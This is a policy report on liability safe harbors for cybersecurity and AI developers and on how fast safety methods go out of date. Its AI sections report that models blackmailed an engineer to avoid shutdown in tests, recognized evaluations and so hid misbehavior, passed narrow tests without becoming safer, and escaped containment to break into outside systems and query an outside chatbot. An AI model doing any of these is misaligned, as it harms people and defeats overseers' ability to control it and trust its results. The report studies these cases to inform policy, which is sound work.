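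The Texas Business and Commerce Code, *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), sets simplified requirements for companies with fewer than 20 employees, including "password policies" and staff training. It does not specify which password policies, so forced password changes might qualify. Larger companies must follow a framework, and if a revised standard sets an implementation date more than a year away, they can wait until then to comply. The standards body can therefore lengthen the grace period, whereas in Iowa it can only shorten it.

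Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies from class actions without requiring any security program. A company that uses old techniques keeps that protection unless its conduct amounts to gross negligence or worse. Oklahoma's 2026 law names no framework, so nothing in it can go out of date, but it gives companies less certainty because a court must still decide whether their safeguards were reasonable.

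Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a safe harbor bill in June 2024. He objected that it would protect companies for only substantially complying with standards, and so would encourage them to do the minimum. This is a version of the freezing hypothesis, though the veto letter offered no evidence for it. West Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill in March because he was worried about how it might apply to claims against social media companies, according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024).

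Congress has offered a smaller reward. Under a 2021 federal law that Curtiss describes, health-care organizations that have followed recognized security practices for at least a year can get lower fines and shorter audits, but no defense against lawsuits. The one-year condition stops a company from adopting a framework right after a breach and claiming credit for it.

In late 2026, some senators proposed to limit liability in the telecommunications industry. In EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the director of a privacy group objects that people are discovering vulnerabilities much faster because of AI systems. If he is right, a one-year grace period like the one Ohio chose in 2018 now exposes the public to more newly discovered flaws than it did then.

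### What is known about the effects

No published study appears to have measured whether a safe harbor changed any company's security. According to Curtiss, Ohio's law had not been tested in court as of January 2026, more than seven years after it took effect. Bob Hackett, a state senator who co-sponsored it, suggested that the law probably discourages some people from suing and may give businesses a greater sense of protection. Both effects are plausible, but neither requires better security. A company might feel protected because it improved its security program, or it might have just stopped worrying.

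The absence of rulings also weakens the incentive, because no company can be sure how a judge will interpret "reasonably conforms". The defense covers only tort claims brought under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, but a national retailer will face claims from customers in many other states after a breach.

There is more evidence about mandatory rules. *What Work?*, a 2021 dissertation study by Grindal, compared the trend in reported breaches before and after four interventions: a Massachusetts data security law, a federal law on health records, federal enforcement against the Wyndham hotel company, and cybersecurity rules from New York's financial regulator. The first three had no visible effect. There were about 27 fewer reported breaches in the year after the New York rules.

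Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why only New York's rules seemed to work. Those rules are fairly specific, and the banks and insurers they cover must certify their compliance every year. But one success in four, measured by reported breaches, is thin evidence, and none of the four was a liability defense. Grindal warns against generalizing from that one success.

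Grindal notes that a model law for insurance companies resembles New York's rules, and Ohio adopted a version of it. A separate section of the Ohio Revised Code, *Affirmative defense*, gives insurance licensees that comply with this law a defense against tort claims over a breach. Licensees must comply anyway, so the defense is an added incentive, not their only reason to have a security program. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of combining the mandate with the defense either.

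### Evidence from notification laws

Every state also requires companies to notify people whose data has been stolen. These laws offer a test of whether the prospect of bad publicity and lawsuits makes companies keep their security current, although the laws are not safe harbors.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, measured updating directly by examining the software that 213,810 companies used to run their websites. Web servers often include their software version when they send a page, and the Internet Archive had saved years of these messages. Murciano-Goroff used them to determine how old each company's software was, and compared companies based in California with others before and after the state passed the first breach notification law in 2002.

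The law made Californian companies' server software only 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer. Another estimate in the paper is 0.33 months, or about ten days, though the difference was about a month for the most popular websites. Companies with older software were also more likely to suffer a breach, so software age was a meaningful measure of security. The study may understate the effect, because the law also applied to companies elsewhere with Californian customers, some of which were in the comparison group. Even so, ten days is a small response to a law that created a new risk of lawsuits.

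Such a small change might not show up in the number of breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) used the different dates on which states passed their laws to look for an effect between 2005 and 2019. It found no significant change in the number of breaches or exposed records. Laws that let residents sue over late notification did no better. Identity theft declined in the early years, but not over the whole period. Notification laws also make breaches easier to count, which could hide some real improvement.

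Customers may not punish companies enough for breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that disclosing a breach reduces a company's revenue. *Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) cites a study of 43 companies in which an average-sized breach was associated with a stronger brand, perhaps because of the publicity, although the largest breaches damaged reputations. If customers don't punish a company, it has fewer reasons to improve its security once a safe harbor removes the threat of lawsuits.

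Many notification laws contain their own small safe harbor, which exempts a company from notifying anyone if the stolen data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with this exemption, as supporters of safe harbors would predict. The study did not find that encryption reduced publicized data losses. Losses through internal fraud and missing equipment increased, possibly because staff became less careful. This is the closest evidence on what happens when a law rewards one named technique.

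### Europe requires the updates themselves

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to fix vulnerabilities in products they have already sold. Ohio's law, by contrast, applies to companies that hold personal data and rewards them for following a framework.

Suppose researchers discover a flaw in a home router two years after its release. The manufacturer must deal with it without delay, usually with a free security update. This duty lasts for the product's support period, which must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where appropriate, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. If criminals are exploiting the flaw, the manufacturer must alert the authorities within 24 hours of finding out. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5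 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Automatic installation matters because a patch protects only the computers that have it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack locked the files on roughly 230,000 computers and cost an estimated $4 billion, as Shackelford and colleagues recount. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many people and organizations had not installed it.

Under the Act, a manufacturer must update its product when a flaw is discovered, so it can't wait for a new edition of a standard. But this duty mainly concerns vulnerabilities. A manufacturer whose product has no known flaw does not have to replace an adequate technique with a better one. Regulators must also presume that a product meets the Act's requirements to the extent that it follows the relevant official European standards. If those standards fall behind, manufacturers may have little reason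 to exceed them in new designs. The presumption does not stop injured customers from suing over missing updates under the EU's new product liability rules.

The reporting duties began in September 2026 and most other duties apply from December 11, 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the Act makes products safer. The Act mostly excludes services that run entirely on a provider's own servers, so it would apply more readily to an AI model that customers buy and download than to a chatbot they use through a website.

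## How quickly do AI alignment and evaluation methods go out of date?

Some AI alignment and evaluation methods have gone out of date within two to four months. The best-known AI standards are due for review only about every five years, and even the leading developers often leave their own safety frameworks unchanged for most of a year. A defense that named a technique could therefore keep protecting its use for years after it went out of date. Most of these standards and frameworks name no technique, so, like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, they let a developer keep using an outdated technique.

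### How long particular methods lasted

A training method goes out of date when models change or when researchers find that it fixes less than it seemed to. A test goes out of date when nearly every model passes it or when models can detect that they are being tested.

Until 2025, Anthropic taught its Claude models to avoid harm mostly through examples of ordinary conversation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training was enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but that it did not prepare them to use software tools and act on their own. This became clear with the Claude 4 family in May 2025.

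In June 2025 Anthropic published a test that included a scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of Kutasov and colleagues' work, no Claude model has done so since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Within four months, the test no longer distinguished between new Claude models, although a model that failed it would still have a serious problem.

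A perfect score can also mean that the model has recognized the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly found no misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognized that it was being tested, and when researchers suppressed its internal signs of that recognition, some of the misbehavior returned. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated situations. Anthropic replaced it with Petri 2.0 in January 2026, partly to make the simulations harder to recognize.

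Developers also look for misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers from several leading companies recommended this in July 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that the method may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol.

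| Method | In use from | What overtook it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training based on conversations | 2023 or earlier | Claude 4 misbehaved when using tools, May 2025 | Two years or more |
| Blackmail test, for comparing Claude models | June 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly, October 2025 | 4 months |
| Training on cases that resemble the test | September 2025 | Anthropic used other methods for Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 months |
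| First version of Petri | October 2025 | Petri 2.0, January 2026 | 3 months |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | July 2025 | Still in use, but newer models reveal less, late 2026 | About 17 months so far |

These cases show how quickly a method can go out of date, not how long a typical method lasts. Quick failures are easier to notice and date, and most of the cases come from one company that publishes a lot about its mistakes.

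### Passing the test without becoming safer

The third method in the table matters most for a best-practice defense because it worked on the test but failed elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained the model on them. The misbehavior rate fell only to 15 percent.

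They then had the model write its responses under extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, and removed the instructions before training. The responses explained why the model was declining to misbehave, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent. A larger set of such responses, about 85 million tokens (word fragments), reduced it to about 1 percent.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

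Training on a different kind of example generalized better. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. For instance, the user might have a reasonable goal but need to evade oversight to reach it. With just 3 million tokens of such advice, Kutasov and colleagues matched the best result from the test-like cases, and the model also did better in an older version of the audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In another experiment, training on these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

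Suppose a defense required developers to train their models against blackmail and confirm the result with the blackmail test. A developer could qualify with either kind of training, since both reduce the blackmail rate to about 1 percent, but only one improved the model's behavior in the wider audit.

Naming the better method would not solve the problem. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate was 19 percent, barely below the initial 22 percent. A developer could truthfully say that it trains its models on ethical advice and get almost no benefit. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models given identical alignment training adopted different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

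Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older and smaller Claude models, and they don't claim that their methods prevent every kind of misbehavior. Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

There is also evidence that training aimed at particular tests can work beyond them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten problems, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimized for, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This may be because the agents had to improve results on several tests of each problem at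 once, so they could not succeed by exploiting the quirks of one.

If so, a defense that required good results on several tests, including some the developer had not seen, would be harder to satisfy with a narrow fix. But the same study suggests methods may soon be replaced even faster. The agents tested each idea with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

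### How often the documents change

The documents that a defense might cite change at very different rates.

| Document | Editions up to December 2025 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023, with a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 | Formal review planned by 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Review at least every five years |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Review "as appropriate" under the EU's AI Act |
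| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023, October 2024, March 2025, May 2025 | 6 weeks to 13 months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023, April 2025 | 16 months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 | About 8 months |

The last three are developers' own policies for testing their models for severe dangers and deciding what safeguards to add. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve such policies, all of which provide for updates.

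Suppose each edition of a standard names the best test available at publication, and researchers find a better one six months later. If the standards body revises the standard every five years, developers that follow it will use an outdated test for 54 of every 60 months, or 90 percent of the time. With yearly revisions, the share falls to half. As with Ohio's data-security law, shortening the grace period would help much less than revising the standard more often.

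Even a quick standards body can act only on what it knows. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 but did not publish Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of its new training until May 2026. For more than five months, outsiders had no detailed public evidence that training on test-like cases generalized poorly.

The calculation doesn't apply directly to NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, because neither names a particular test. NIST's framework does ask organizations to assess regularly whether their metrics are still appropriate. A plaintiff could cite that against a developer still relying on the blackmail test in 2026. But the developer could reply, as a company could under Ohio's law, that it had reviewed the test and decided to keep it.

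Frequent revision does not always make a document stricter. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to December 18, 2023, listed persuasion as a danger to track. Version 2 dropped it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets European and Californian rules, covers harmful manipulation again, as the EU Code requires. If a defense had followed the latest edition of each developer's own policy, OpenAI could have kept its protection in 2025 without testing for persuasion.

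### Who decides what is "state of the art" in Europe

The EU Code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is not a defense against lawsuits. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and relies heavily on the phrase "state of the art".

The Code distinguishes the state of the art from best practice. Best practice is what the developers of these models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce severe risks. The state of the art goes beyond that, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. A developer that signs this chapter must keep both its safety framework and its model evaluations at least up to the state of the art.

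As written, this is a demanding technological-advancement test. The better jailbreak test in the earlier example could become the state of the art in June, before any developer had adopted it. The Code does not specify how much evidence a new method needs to count as the state of the art, and nobody publishes a dated list of methods that qualify.

The developer makes the first judgment, in its own framework and in the report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can disagree and ask for more information, and the Commission can impose fines, which the EU's Court of Justice can review. A developer that keeps using the January test might therefore not learn that it has fallen behind until long after June. The AI Office has a similar problem, because much of the leading research happens inside the companies it supervises and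 may be unpublished.

The Code makes up for some of this with fixed deadlines. A developer must assess its framework at least once a year and, for its most capable models, must usually consider updating its report at least every six months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* also describes this schedule. The Code also requires developers to define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When a model reaches the highest level, its developer must define a higher one, even if nobody has revised the Code. However, this requirement does not update the tests that show which level the model has reached.

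### OpenAI's safeguards in 2026

Incidents can force changes before a scheduled review would. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They used an internal software service as a message board and a route to the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring, along with a two-week pause in some training.

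Another gap appeared on September 20, when a model in training that was supposed to be offline sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

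In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more thorough redesign. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), covers the main changes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

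A standard that named the best containment measures in mid-August would have needed revision within five weeks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, describes its guidelines as "best practices" that reflect current learning and will probably evolve.

OpenAI made these changes without a liability defense, under pressure from investigations, bad publicity and possible lawsuits. A defense would have removed only part of that pressure, so OpenAI might still have made many of these changes.

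### Do processes last longer than techniques?

Supporters of process standards can point to practices that have changed much less. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine practices, including evaluating models, monitoring misuse, reporting information about models and controlling training data. Almost three years later, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* identified five current safeguards, which still included testing before release, filtering training data and monitoring. The tests and filters have changed a lot, but a rule written in 2023 that required developers to test their models, report incidents and document their decisions would still make sense.

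*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends different schedules for auditing models and companies, because conclusions about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, while a company's governance and safety culture change slowly enough for periodic reviews. Auditors would re-examine a model after a major release or serious incident and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Their findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held. A best-practice defense could similarly keep a stable list of duties but set much shorter time limits on the methods used to carry them out.

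But processes also go out of date, especially in their timing. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute had to change its own practice too. It had given AI agents internet access in cybersecurity tests to match the tools a real attacker would have, and some of the agents took action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design.

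The Hugging Face break-in showed the same weakness in testing before release, one of the most stable practices. The break-in happened during a test, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A developer could have fully followed a 2023 rule on testing before release and still caused the harm.

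## What would the liability defenses written for AI so far reward?

Most of the defenses written for AI so far would reward a developer for publishing its safety methods or getting someone to certify them. Few would withdraw that protection if researchers found a better method. As of December 2026, the strongest defenses are still proposals, and the two that state legislatures have passed mainly protect companies from the state's attorney general, not from people injured by a model.

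### State laws that name a framework

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with either the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, or another recognized framework. If the company discovers the violation through user feedback or by attacking its own system to find flaws, it has a defense without following a framework.

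The Texas law's current-version clause has no grace period, but it matters only when NIST revises its profile. Until then, a company that adopted the 2024 profile and stopped there would keep this part of the defense. It might keep it longer by relying on another framework, because "most recent version" refers to NIST's document. The law does more to encourage companies to look for violations, since a company that never looks can't qualify for the defense.

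The original version of Colorado's 2024 act used a similar formula for discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. It gave a company a defense if the company found and cured a violation and was otherwise following the latest version of NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect. Neither text created a new right for injured people to sue, so neither defense would have mattered much to a stranger injured by a criminal who used a model.

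### Private certifiers that compete for developers

Ball's 2025 proposal, in which licensed private bodies certify developers, concerns lawsuits like that stranger's. A legislature would create a commission of officials and outside experts to license the bodies, which would need technical skill and independence from the AI industry. A developer could choose a body and meet its standards, or stay under ordinary tort law. As long as it passed annual audits, a certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, except in cases of recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

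Ball limits the protection to misuse, and explains the limit by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, but a homeowner can sue a power company whose badly maintained line starts a fire. Similarly, a developer would remain liable if its own model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes would also survive.

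This limit determines which techniques could freeze. A certified developer would have less legal reason to improve its defenses against jailbreaks, but as much legal reason as before to contain the models it uses internally. The protection probably would not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

The proposal also includes weaker versions. Immunity could stop at a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, above which the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Alternatively, a rebuttable presumption could replace immunity and cover every tort claim. Ball expects some developers would then decline to join. The stranger could try to overturn the presumption by showing that a better jailbreak test had come out in June. Under full immunity, that evidence would matter only if it helped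 prove gross negligence or worse.

Ball argues that competition would keep standards from freezing. Several bodies would try different standards, and one that found a better or cheaper way to check safety could attract developers. Some might specialize in open models or robotics. AI could also speed up the work by generating new evaluations and monitoring developers between audits. The government would set few rules about methods, so it would have few to amend. Later, lawmakers could judge the bodies by results, such as how many injuries their clients' models caused.

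But competition can also reward bodies that update their requirements slowly. If one body demands the June test and another accepts the January test, a developer that wants to save money will choose the second. The commission could revoke the lenient body's license and end the protection of all its clients, but Ball calls this a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct. Being six months behind the research probably would not qualify. The commission also could not order the body to catch up, because it would have no broad power to make rules.

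Because developers can leave, there is also a limit to how much a certifier can demand. A developer that expects to pay $5 million a year in damages won't spend $8 million on precautions to avoid them unless the certificate has some other value. Ball thinks it would have such value, because business customers, especially in regulated industries, would trust a certified developer more. If that is right, reputation could support higher standards than immunity alone.

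A developer that adopted the January test and nothing newer would keep its immunity until its next audit, up to a year later. The certifier would then decide whether to renew its certificate. A yearly audit is much better than a standard that nobody revises for five years, but the certifier could still renew the certificate without requiring anything new.

Ball has also drafted a federal statute that takes a different approach. It would set uniform national obligations for developers but preserve state authority over general laws, including the common law.

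### How California's defense disappeared

California came closest to adopting the certification plan. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the state bill SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would designate private certifiers. A developer would have an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage if the model had a valid certificate when the injury occurred. The defense would cover all such claims except those of intentional misconduct, so it was broader than the one Ball proposed.

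The bill dealt with outdated methods more directly. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if new technology had made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Each designation expired after three years. Developers also had a reason to keep their certificates valid, because the defense was tied to the date of injury.

The rules on renewing certificates were weaker. Each certifier had to decide how long a certificate would last and which model updates would require a new one. A developer that added a better safeguard might have to get certified again, while one that changed nothing could rely on its old certificate until it expired. Without an exception for safety improvements, the defense could have discouraged the updates it was meant to reward.

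The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity discourages careful planning and forces injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also pointed out that certifiers would audit their own independence, and that Fathom hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, usually on opposing sides, both opposed the bill. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies are making a good-faith effort.

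Legislators then weakened the defense in stages. By May 2025 it had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill stalled later that month. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version built around a state standards commission. The June version would have required the commission to review its standards at least once a year, and the provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer included a defense. AI safety groups supported this version, and technology trade associations opposed it.

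At least one leading developer was by then asking for binding rules. In 2024 Anthropic had argued that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement but that nobody yet knew what the standards should be. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. He compared frontier models to airplanes and said the government should be able to block the release of models that fail.

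California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organizations. No developer has to hire one. If a model harms someone, the fact that an auditor examined it under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

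California thus ended up close to the usual American rule that compliance is only evidence. A developer that had an audit in January and none afterward could still tell a jury about it in December, and the injured person could reply that the audit had used an obsolete test. The wording refers to the performance of an audit rather than its result, so a plaintiff could also try to use an unfavorable audit. That may make nervous developers less willing to pay for one.

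The pressure to keep standards current also weakened. The agency must now review its criteria "regularly" instead of at least once a year, and obsolete methods are no longer a listed reason for ending an auditor's designation. These changes matter less than they would have in 2025, because an outdated audit no longer defeats a claim.

### The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported

An Illinois bill would have given much stronger protection while requiring much less. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also known as SB 3444, covers only "critical harms", which are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime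 if a person did it.

A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. The protocol has to summarize the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum quality for any of them. A developer that promised to run only the January test would qualify by running it.

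Only the recklessness condition might force the developer to keep up. A court might well call the developer reckless if it ran the June test, learned that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and did nothing. But a developer that never ran the test might seem merely careless, and the bill protects careless developers. Skipping the test could therefore be the safest legal course.

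The bill also waives the need for a new protocol or report when a developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, between a new model and one it has already evaluated. The waiver depends on differences between the models, even if better tests have become available since the evaluation. A weak test might miss a difference that would have ended the waiver, so one evaluation could support several later releases.

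A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for general-purpose AI. These are far more demanding, because the EU Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art. But the Illinois bill requires only that the developer agree, and it does not expressly end the protection if the developer later breaks the Code. The developer could instead sign an agreement letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The agency could use the June test as soon as it came out, but the bill would not require the developer to fix any problems the test revealed.

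Under the Illinois bill's size threshold, ordinary liability law would apply to a disaster that injured 99 people and did limited property damage, but with one more victim the developer could be immune. Ball's optional cap does the opposite, reducing or removing protection when the damage is greatest. The bill would remove whatever deterrent liability provides against the largest disasters. Illinois legislators could answer that this deterrent is weaker because a developer can't pay for a catastrophe anyway, but the largest developers could pay for much of a $1 billion disaster.

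PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support as a notable shift, because the company had mostly opposed restrictive bills and was now backing one that critics considered unusually permissive. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no vote on the bill, which the Senate sent back to its Assignments Committee on May 22.

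Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that third-party audits become mandatory in 2028 and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that had published its framework would still have to report incidents and undergo audits under SB 315, whereas SB 3444 would have required almost nothing more.

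### Protection for AI that professionals use

The federal RISE Act, a Senate bill from June 2025, covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other learned professionals use to serve their clients. The AI's developers would get immunity for errors if they published documents explaining how they trained and tested the model and how they intended it to behave. The bill would preempt state-law claims over such errors, according to the clause reproduced on Congress.wiki, but would still allow claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside the professional's work.

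As introduced, the bill requires a developer to revise its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way the model fails. That is the shortest grace period in any of these texts, but it applies only to the documents, not to the model. Suppose a developer learns that its medical model misreads the dosage of a common drug. It could add a warning within 30 days, leave the model as it is, and remain immune. The doctor would then have to catch the error. Immunity for device makers seems to have shifted liability toward doctors after *Riegel*, and this bill would do so by design.

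Some federal proposals would not even require documents. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be liable when third parties misuse their tools. Because that protection has no conditions, a developer would not have to adopt the January test in the first place.

Other federal drafts address audits without offering immunity in return. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to third-party audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists civil penalties and court injunctions for developers that fail to comply.

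### Texts that refuse to make compliance conclusive

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would declare that a frontier model is a product. Complying with a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice would not by itself defeat liability. Keeping up with the state of the art would not defeat it either if the developer fell short of the bill's list of good practices.

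That list includes watching how a model behaves after release, updating or withdrawing it promptly, and making its safeguards reasonably robust against jailbreaks. A developer must also keep its evaluation results and incident reports for at least six years. If it can't produce them, a court may assume they would have hurt its case. This reduces the advantage of not keeping records, but it does less to address tests that a developer never ran.

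Courts would judge a developer by the state of the art on the date of the conduct at issue, but the bill leaves unclear whether that conduct is releasing the model in January or running it in December. The June test would count toward the state of the art only if the later date applies. The Future of Life Institute refers to how developers maintain their models as well as how they release them, which favors the later date. A developer that stopped testing in January would then have little protection by December, though it could still present its January testing as evidence of care.

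The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) goes further and imposes strict liability for catastrophes. It treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category courts have traditionally applied to work such as blasting with explosives. Under this rule, the developer in the earlier example would adopt technique B, provided the developer could pay for the harm.

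A federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would apply to any liability suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm and the conduct came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. It would therefore reach models released long ago. That could give developers a reason to fix or retire old models before the bill passes, but later improvements could not undo harm that had already happened.

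Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, Targeted News Service reports. It concerns harm caused by developers' AI agents, Wu writes. Making lawsuits easier would give a developer more reason to update an outdated technique, because the developer would be more likely to have to pay for harm. The draft's effect on whether developers keep outdated techniques would also depend on how much weight it let courts give to compliance. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

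Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would rely on regulation to keep developers up to date. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Passing the examination would create "no immunity, safe harbor, or presumption against liability" under state law.

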